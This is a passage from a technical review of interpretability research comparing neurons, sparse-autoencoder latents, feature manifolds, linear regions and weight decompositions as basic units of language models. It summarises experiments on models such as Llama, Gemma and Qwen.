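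Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per template, took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Then they calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

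"Nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the full model has a difference of 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 4.6, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. They also ablated the circuit and left everything else alone. The same formula then gives what they call completeness, which should be close to 0.

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents did. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, as good as the latents. The latents came from published autoencoders with eight latents for each dimension of the layer, and the researchers allowed circuits to include the autoencoders' error terms. They also found supporting results in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Activations still did better than outputs when the researchers scored neurons without contrasting sentences, which matters because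 most text doesn't come in pairs.

The roughly 200 neurons make up 0.04% of the model's total, but they are not the whole mechanism. The test removes MLP neurons and leaves the attention layers working. Averaging also preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons determine whether the verb is singular or plural, which is a narrower task than producing a grammatical sentence.

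The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. That is too many for a person to check, whereas 200 neuron descriptions can be read in an afternoon.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies RelP to models at different stages of training to find the smallest set of neurons that is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for agreement at the subject of the sentence. After a model had learned agreement, further training kept shrinking this set, and largely the same neurons remained important. This happened even though training gave no obvious reward for being easy to interpret.

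### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known Anthropic study that used cross-layer transcoders. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In Anthropic's graph, separate groups of latents represented these steps.

Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question they kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens. This gave 257 neurons. They used automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to, chosen from 20 candidates by how well they predicted the neuron's activations. By hand, they then picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

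| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The neurons for Dallas were near the beginning of the model and those that promote "Austin" were near the end, as expected. The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the groups changed the model's most likely answer in ways that matched the groups' labels. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

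Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. It is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The state is the intermediate step, so this is good evidence that the model works out the state before the capital. The multipliers were also modest, whereas Templeton and colleagues needed a far more extreme value for the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

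The six groups are less convincing as an independent discovery, because Anthropic had already published the categories and the researchers knew what to look for among the 257 neurons. The diagram leaves out 234 of them, and the researchers also excluded 12 neurons from all the circuits by hand. The labels are less accurate than the table suggests. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un".

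Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe neurons. They have since built an automated system for this. They recommend learning as much as possible from neurons first, until researchers know more about what the true features are like, and comparing every new kind of dictionary with neurons. Other work has found similarly small sets of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a few neurons carry out rules of thumb for arithmetic, such as detecting the range a number falls in.

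### Goodfire's tests on a modern model

A circuit for one task could be sparse even if most neurons could not be interpreted. Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore studied neurons in general, using Alibaba's mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They set out three ways neurons could fail as units: they might rarely have an identifiable function, they might respond strongly to too many kinds of input for a short description to cover, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict their activity.

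The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

This result seems to conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its causal effect. Both could be true, because the top 3% of activations in a billion tokens of text is 30 million, while a researcher who looks at a neuron's strongest examples usually sees a few dozen. Tigges and colleagues' result supports studying a neuron's strong activations, but not judging the neuron by the few dozen strongest.

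Tigges and colleagues next asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons had caused the activation and which later neurons used it, and sorted these small circuits into clusters they call modes. Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron has a few jobs that a short description can cover.

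Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Other tests then checked whether the descriptions were any use:

- A model that saw only the description predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that it could have repaired.
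- Texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to reject. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the description misclassifies 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. Among a million passages, it would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 active ones, but also 49,950 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be correct. A harder test would use passages that are close to the neuron's topic but don't activate it. The simulation is stronger evidence, because it tests how strongly the neuron responds to each token and how that response affects the model.

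These results make the low scores neurons received in 2023 look outdated, at least for recent models. But the tools have improved as much as the models. Changes to the architecture may also have helped. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a layer hold more features without losing sparsity, and that mixture-of-experts layers enforce sparsity directly.

Even a perfect description of each neuron might not explain what several of them do together. According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. His deliberately silly example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. thezvi quotes Cammarata's reply to this kind of problem. Cammarata argues that as researchers explain more of a network, each new explanation has to fit everything around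 it, and that larger models make this easier because their neurons are narrower.

### Dividing a neuron's activity

Some neurons still have several meanings. Researchers who want to keep neurons as their units can divide a neuron's activity instead of replacing the neuron with a direction.

The simplest way to divide a neuron is by the sign of its activation. Positive and negative activations of a gated neuron have opposite effects, because the neuron adds its output weights in one case and subtracts them in the other. Arora and colleagues describe the two signs separately, so the unit that flips Austin to Texas is the negative half of neuron 8079. Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B also counts these halves, or "poles". Counting them separately in Llama 3.1 8B would raise the number of units in a layer from 14,336 to 28,672. That is still a small dictionary, and the sign can be read from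 the network without training another model.

A neuron's activations can also be divided by strength. Cammarata describes one neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and another that responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to people connected with him. Ignoring the weak activations leaves a narrower meaning. In small samples he has examined closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when he considers only strong activations. The cutoff is a choice, however, and he opposes using the same one for every neuron. A high enough cutoff would make almost any neuron seem to have a single meaning, so researchers need to show what the model loses without the activations they leave out, as Tigges and colleagues did.

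The remaining method is to divide a neuron's strong activations by what caused them, as Dreyer and colleagues do in PURE. Goodfire's modes also depend on the later neurons that use the signal, while NeuronScope clusters the activations by meaning. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, is a simple way to find such clusters. It also reports that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons.

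Dividing a neuron's activations by cause can separate its meanings for the researcher without separating them for the network. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 4 either because an earlier neuron detected Colorado or because another detected a tornado. A researcher can tell which by looking at the earlier neurons. But the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, so a later neuron can distinguish them only with information from elsewhere.

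Goodfire's article includes two case studies of how the model does this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* hypothesizes more generally that a small set of neurons active at the same time identifies each cluster. If that is right, a polysemantic neuron's separate meanings depend on which other neurons are active with it, and the case for single neurons becomes a case for groups wherever a neuron has more than one important mode.

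### Training a network to have clean neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so it can't easily collect unrelated signals from many earlier units or spread its own signal over many later ones.

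To find a circuit, the researchers removed as many units as they could while the model still did a simple task well. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same prediction error. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the closing mark goes.

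At a fixed size, models with fewer nonzero weights predict text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability. This result seems to conflict with Cammarata's claim that ordinary networks are already clean. If he is right, getting clean neurons should not require such a loss of performance or so much extra computation. But Gao and colleagues constrained the connections as well as the neurons, and the 100,000 connections in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit suggest that connections may be harder to simplify than neurons. In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned maps between their activations, so that the sparse circuits might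 help explain the ordinary model.

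## The case that neither neurons nor single directions are basic

A neuron's activation on a token is a single number, and so is the projection of a token's activations onto a direction. Treating either as the basic unit therefore assumes that features vary only in strength. Some researchers think that many features need more than one number to describe them. Others think that researchers should look for basic units somewhere other than in activations.

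### Features that need a plane

The days of the week form a cycle, since Monday follows Sunday. A straight line can't represent this cycle because its ends are far apart, but a circle can, and a circle needs two dimensions.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguished representations with several dimensions that are one feature from those that are several features side by side. They call a representation reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and breeds of dog are an example of the second. Points spread around a circle can't be split either way. On a circle of radius 1 centered at zero, the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one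 is 1, so the two are not independent, yet both are nonzero at most points.

A sparse autoencoder cuts such a circle into many latents. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and every latent is a direction of length 1 in the same plane. Activations can't be negative, but four latents pointing right, left, up and down can still rebuild every point exactly. A point halfway between right and up needs an activation of 0.71 from each of two latents, or 1.41 in total. A latent that pointed straight at it would need only 1. The sparsity penalty depends on this total, so extra latents keep reducing the loss:

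| Evenly spaced latents | Largest total activation for any point on the circle |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 1.005 |

The number of latents therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, not on how many parts the feature has. A list of 32 latents also doesn't show that they form a circle.

Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 they found that the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order.

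To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the model's activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector.

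But GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable features of this kind and didn't know whether more exist.

Defenders of directions can accept this result without giving up much. Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is still "linear" in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, and that the activation vector can still be a sum of many features. They revise the linear representation hypothesis so that some features lie in planes instead of along lines, but they keep the directions already found.

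### A ring or seven points

Defenders of directions could also argue that the circle is only seven separate points, so each day could have its own direction with nothing lost between the points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the residual stream for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation along it at a steady speed.

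When they moved the activation at layer 2, the model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Moving it at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change. That could explain why Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, who intervened late in the network, had found smooth behaviour.

Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation towards Sunday, as if the ring also represented the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation halfway to the next day, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the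 ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, almost at right angles to the days.

Sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps either. They moved the activation towards the centre along one day's line instead of around the ring. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

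These results support the view that single directions are basic, since a day's direction and the distance from the centre describe most of what the researchers found. The interventions by Engels and colleagues fit this description too, because they mostly moved activations between the seven points. But neighbouring days are about 51° apart on average, so their directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.62, whereas superposition usually involves nearly perpendicular directions. Seven unrelated directions also would not explain why the days are in calendar order.

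The experiment provides little evidence about other features, because days are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues left continuous features such as colour for later work. They also found that the output scores for the names of the days contributed substantially to the steps but didn't fully explain them.

### Counting along a curve

The number of characters in a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this count to decide when to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters have passed since the last line break.

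The averages of the residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The curve is a simple manifold, a shape that looks like flat space when viewed closely enough. A single number, the character count, gives the position along it.

Before they looked for the curve, the researchers found ten latents that each responded to a range of counts. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so such a high score doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along one direction rather than a curve.

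Storing the count along a curve makes it easier to compare with the width of the line. An attention head compares tokens with dot products. If the count and the width were stored as plain numbers, the head could only multiply them. After 45 characters, a line 50 characters wide would score 2,250 and one 100 wide would score 4,500, even though the shorter line is about to end. When both quantities lie on curves, a head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that the dot product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this with different offsets, and together they estimate how much room is left.

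In one test, the text was 42 characters into a line and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers replaced the activation's position on the curve with the average position for other character counts. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions greatly affected the model's loss only where the next token was a line break.

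A defender of directions can reply that the ten latents describe the same thing as the curve. Two or three of them are active at a time, and combining their directions in different proportions recreates the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues accept this and treat latents and curves as two descriptions of one object. They also made little progress with probes until they had learned from the latents what to look for.

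They object that stopping at the latents makes the explanation needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". Ten latents for the count and ten for the width would give 100 possible connections to examine, while the curves need one rotation. But the researchers could study the curve only because they knew which quantity it represented and could calculate it for any text. For a concept like sarcasm, they wouldn't know what to plot. Their evidence also comes from one task in one model, although T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found latents with similar hill-shaped responses in open models. Curves therefore give a simpler description where researchers can find them, but they don't replace directions as a general method.

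### Regions where the network is linear

For a fixed set of active neurons, a ReLU network computes a single linear function, because the ReLU leaves the weighted sums of active neurons unchanged. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same pattern of active neurons form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Each region therefore corresponds to a firing pattern across all the network's neurons.

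*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposes that these regions are the "atoms" of a network and that groups of them are its "molecules". It predicts that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have one meaning, and that the boundaries between regions tend to follow boundaries between meanings.

The account also explains how a direction's meaning can change with strength alone. Suppose an activation has strength s along some direction, and later neurons compute ReLU(s) as the score for "dog" and ReLU(3s − 6) as the score for "wolf". At strength 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the network answers "dog". At strength 4 they are 4 and 6, so it answers "wolf". The direction is the same, but the activation has crossed a boundary at strength 2, where the "wolf" neuron becomes active. If the direction had one fixed meaning, scaling it up should only have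 given more "dog". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* measured how densely the boundaries lie as activation vectors grow. According to Engels and colleagues, the paper identifies areas with few boundaries as the places where a linear representation could be valid.

Gupta and colleagues found some related evidence in a language model. They measured how much a small change at layer 2 alters the residual stream at layer 28. The effect was smallest around the seven days of the week and larger between them, as we would expect if each day had its own stable region. But they didn't measure the boundaries of these regions directly, and they caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the regions that ordinary text occupies.

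The main objection to treating linear regions as basic units is that there are too many to study. A ReLU layer as wide as an MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B would have 2 to the power 14,336 conceivable on/off patterns, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Many of them can't occur, because the layer's input has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, but researchers would still have to group the rest and decide which groups matter. Llama's activation function is also smooth, so the model has no exact linear regions.

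Defenders of directions can reply that a direction only has to keep its meaning at the strengths that ordinary text produces, which in the example might never exceed 2. In transformers with RMSNorm, scaling up the whole residual stream doesn't change the next layer's input, because the normalisation divides out the extra size. Steering is more likely to run into the problem, since it raises one direction and leaves the others alone. This may partly explain why Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers held a latent at ten times its maximum. In practice, the polytope account limits when directions can be trusted, even though its proponents offer regions as a replacement for directions.

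### Components of the weights

Neurons, directions, curves and regions all describe activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for the parts of a network in its weights instead, because training stores what the network learns there. They treat the weights as one long list of numbers and split it into components, each a list of the same length. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any input.

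In this method, a component is simple if it has a low rank and uses few layers. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column and a row of numbers, so it reads along one direction of its input and writes along one direction of its output.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose correct components they knew. In the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the method found one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. In the network with 50 neurons trained on 100 ReLU functions, it found a component for each function, although several neurons helped compute each one. Removing half of the components hardly changed the output as long as the one for the active feature remained. But some components also computed part of the output for another feature, and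 training was very brittle in the smallest network.

The method also needed too much memory to use on a language model, because each component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each piece takes 3,840 numbers to store, while a full-size component takes about 2.4 million.

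*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A piece counts as unnecessary for an input only if it can be removed along with any combination of other unnecessary pieces without much changing the model's output. During training, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

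This rule should prevent a decomposition from splitting one mechanism into many specialised copies, as autoencoders can do with features. Suppose the weights contain a mechanism M, and the decomposition has one copy of M for physics texts and another for recipes. The pieces must add up to M, so the decomposition also needs a piece equal to −M. On a physics text, the recipe copy and −M cancel, so removing both is harmless. But removing only −M leaves the mechanism at twice its proper strength, so the decomposition breaks the rule. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in transcoders.

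The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000, with an average of 205 for each token. Many had recognisable roles, and those in the attention layers typically involved several heads. The researchers edited some of the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

The reconstruction was much less impressive. With only the necessary pieces, the model's loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original. The original had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute. A short search for harmful removals changed the model's predictions moderately, but a search eight times as long destroyed them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't desirable, but the result shows that many supposedly unnecessary pieces matter in some combinations. The model is also very small by current standards. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space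 Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tries to reduce the compute needed by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data.

Even if the method scales, it still describes networks partly in terms of directions. Every rank-one piece reads from one direction and writes to another, and Braun and colleagues point out that their components for the toy model imply more feature directions than the layer has dimensions. A defender of directions can therefore argue that weight components would replace neurons and latents as units of computation, while the directions they operate on would remain units of representation.

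Defenders of neurons have a similar reply. A matrix that contains only one neuron's input weights also has rank one, so a layer's neurons already provide one way of splitting its weights into rank-one pieces. Braun and colleagues reject this split as needlessly long and polysemantic, but Cammarata disputes that it is polysemantic. The 10,000 pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found cover both the MLP and attention layers, yet are fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. This doesn't suggest that the network computes far more things than it has neurons, although a decomposition with such a high loss could have missed many of them.

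## Neurons and learned directions compared on the same models

Several research groups have run the same tests on neurons and latents. The tests measure how accurately words can describe a unit, how well a unit detects a concept that someone named in advance, and how well a set of units reproduces the network's behaviour. A unit can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Describing a unit in words

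In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used language models to write descriptions of millions of latents. To score a description, a model that sees only the description predicts whether the unit is active on new text. Latents score higher than neurons on such tests. This agrees with Anthropic's earlier ratings, in which Templeton and colleagues found that neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, who generally favour neurons, accept the result in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and try to explain it.

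A yes-or-no test suits latents better than neurons. A latent is exactly zero on most tokens, so "active" has a clear meaning. A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, and most of its activations are weak. If every positive activation counts as active, a description of what the neuron does when it is strongly active will look wrong on most of the text.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) gave each unit five descriptions to allow for several meanings. They collected 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorted them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model describe each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had labelled as possibly monosemantic responded to quantities, time periods and indefinite articles, among other things.

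To score a description, they had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 other texts. The score is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fitting text activates the unit more than a randomly chosen other text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Units | Model | Earlier single-description method | Average of the five | Best of the five |
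|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| MLP neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Latents | GPT-2 small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Latents | Gemma 2 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The neurons seem to have better descriptions, but they come from different models than the latents, and from MLP layers instead of the residual stream. The formula Kopf and colleagues give also puts sparse units at a disadvantage, because it gives no credit for ties. Suppose a latent is active on four of the ten fitting texts and on none of the others. The usual AUC counts each tie as half and gives 0.7, but their formula gives 0.4, which is worse than chance. A neuron rarely has the same activation on two texts, so its score barely changes. If their code follows the formula, this could explain the 0.43 for Gemma's latents. In slides about the work, they report that the descriptions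 of Gemma's latents indicated a single meaning in all the layers they studied. The study is good evidence that many neurons need more than one description, but it can't show whether latents are easier to describe than neurons.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents in the same five language models. They treated each MLP neuron as a latent, using its activation as the latent's activation and its output weights as the latent's direction, and ran it through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Neurons and latents scored in a similar range on every test, including the one for descriptions, though latents had a small advantage on some. People inspecting the units by hand found ones with clear concepts almost as easily among neurons as among latents.

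### Strong activations and weaker ones

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that how neurons compare with learned directions depends on which of a neuron's activations the test includes. They treated the positive and negative sides of each gated neuron as separate units and kept only the strongest activations in the layer on each token, usually the top 32, 64 or 128. They studied layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B most closely, where 10,240 neurons give 20,480 units.

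Splitting a gated neuron's activations by sign makes it resemble a latent, because each side responds to roughly one input direction when the neuron is strongly active. When the first of the neuron's two weighted sums, g, is large and positive, the nonlinear function barely changes it, so the activation is roughly g × v, where v is the second sum. If g and v are both 3, increasing either one by 0.1 raises the activation by about 0.3, so the input direction that raises the activation fastest is the sum of the two lists of input weights. If v is −3 instead, the direction that lowers the activation fastest is the first list minus the second.

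They compared these units with transcoder latents in a sorting test. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which of the two units a further excerpt activated. Neurons scored about as well as latents when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably lower when they came from the whole range of recorded activations.

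This fits the earlier evidence that a neuron's weaker activations are more mixed than its strongest ones. But the test can miss polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would pass because it is easy to tell from one that responds to legal terms. The similar scores at the top of the range show that a neuron's strongest examples are about as distinctive as a latent's, not that each neuron has one meaning. Latents are still easier to describe over their whole range, and how much that matters depends on whether the weaker activations affect what the model does.

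### Detecting a named concept

One of the clearest results in favour of latents comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026). It compared latents with a different kind of "neuron", the coordinates of the hidden state, in Gemma 2 2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The datasets labelled texts or words by concept, such as news topic or part of speech. For each unit, the study measured how far apart the distributions of activations for different concepts were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two flat distributions that overlap by half would score 0.71.

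For four news topics in Gemma, the average score was 0.37 for coordinates, 0.65 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Latents scored higher than coordinates on all five datasets. But any unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, even if it responds to only a handful of sports articles in the dataset. This favours large dictionaries, which have many rarely active latents.

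Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to make the models unable to recognise one concept without affecting the others. Their own method reduces an activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. It lowered accuracy on the target news topic by 35 percentage points more than on the other topics when applied to Gemma's coordinates, and by 60 points more when applied to the larger autoencoder's latents. This advantage mostly disappeared when they set the chosen units to zero instead, with latents doing better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. In the DeepSeek model, using latents also harmed ordinary text prediction more. When the target was a part of speech, perplexity rose by 7.1 with latents and by 0.27 with coordinates.

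These results are useful for removing a concept, but they provide little evidence about MLP neurons because the coordinates are in the residual stream.

The main evidence on MLP neurons comes from sparse probes. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, toxicity, programming languages and facts about the world. For each task, they selected one or a few units, much as Gurnee and colleagues did, trained a probe on them, and measured its AUC on new examples.

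| Model | Best neuron | Best latent | 16 neurons | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |

Neurons did at least as well as latents in all nine model-dictionary pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron was clearly better on 79 tasks and the best latent on 15. This is surprising because a dictionary with many more latents than the layer has neurons should be more likely to contain one for any given concept.

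Part of the explanation may be that a neuron has a nonzero activation on almost every token. If a text is only weakly about sport, a sport neuron's activation can be slightly raised while a sport latent's may be zero, and a probe can use the slight rise. According to the paper's main text, this test used only the neurons' strongest activations, but according to its appendix, it used all of them, split by sign. The difference matters because, in tests by Ye and colleagues, keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token lowered the accuracy of sparse probes from 0.827 to 0.768 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.876 to 0.832 in Llama 3.1 8B.

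Ye and colleagues also found that latents scored slightly higher than neurons, at 0.846 for the autoencoder and 0.854 for the transcoder in Gemma 2 2B. They used different tasks, one middle layer and a different transcoder, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task after seeing the test scores. In both studies, the differences between latents and neurons are small compared with the variation between tasks. Even the neurons of a Gemma model with random weights scored 0.798, higher than the ten strongest neurons of the trained model. A high score on these probes is therefore weak evidence that a network has a unit for the concept.

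A similar problem affects the test on which neurons did best. It measures absorption, which occurs when a dictionary divides a simple concept, such as "words that begin with S", among several latents. Lower scores are better, and neurons scored 0.000 while the autoencoder for Gemma scored 0.087. But the random network scored 0.007, so a low score doesn't show that the units are meaningful.

### Word pairs

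The tasks on which latents did better were consistently about pairs of words, such as the compound phrases that Gurnee and colleagues had studied. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health". The probe had to distinguish texts that contained a pair from texts that contained only one of its words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron had an average AUC of 0.891 and the best latent 0.988. With eight units each, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for latents.

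They then took the best unit for each pair and looked at the text that activated it most in a large collection of web pages. This text contained the target pair in 75.6% of cases for latents and in none for neurons. The neurons the probe had found respond more to "public health" than to "public" or "health" in other phrases, but they respond even more strongly to other text.

Probing can fail to reveal this because the probe's examples cover so few kinds of text. Suppose a pair appears 3,000 times in a billion tokens, the minimum for inclusion in the test. If a neuron is active on every occurrence and on only 0.1% of all other tokens, the pair accounts for just 0.3% of its activations. On the probe's small set of examples, half of which contain the pair, the same neuron could look like a nearly perfect detector of it.

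The 75.6% comes from Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained, and it depends on the dictionary as well as the network. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once reached 21.7%, while one trained in the ordinary way reached only 2.6%, although the two had the same AUC. Neurons reached 0.6%. Latents do better than neurons in every case, but the size of the gap depends largely on how researchers train them. Neurons come closer to latents in mixture-of-experts models, because these models have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron among the experts matched the word pair in 20.1% of cases.

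Transcoders can also isolate a concept by combining neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on the word, but none responded only to "red". One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of their transcoders had latents whose strongest activating examples all contained "red". A weighted sum of four neurons had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction that one of these latents writes to the residual stream, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. This latent is therefore close to a small group of neurons, as advocates of groups would predict.

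Neurons are thus at least competitive with latents for broad concepts such as sentiment, but latents are much better for narrow ones such as a particular phrase. A researcher looking for something specific and rare has good reason to train a dictionary of latents.

### Reconstruction and replacement

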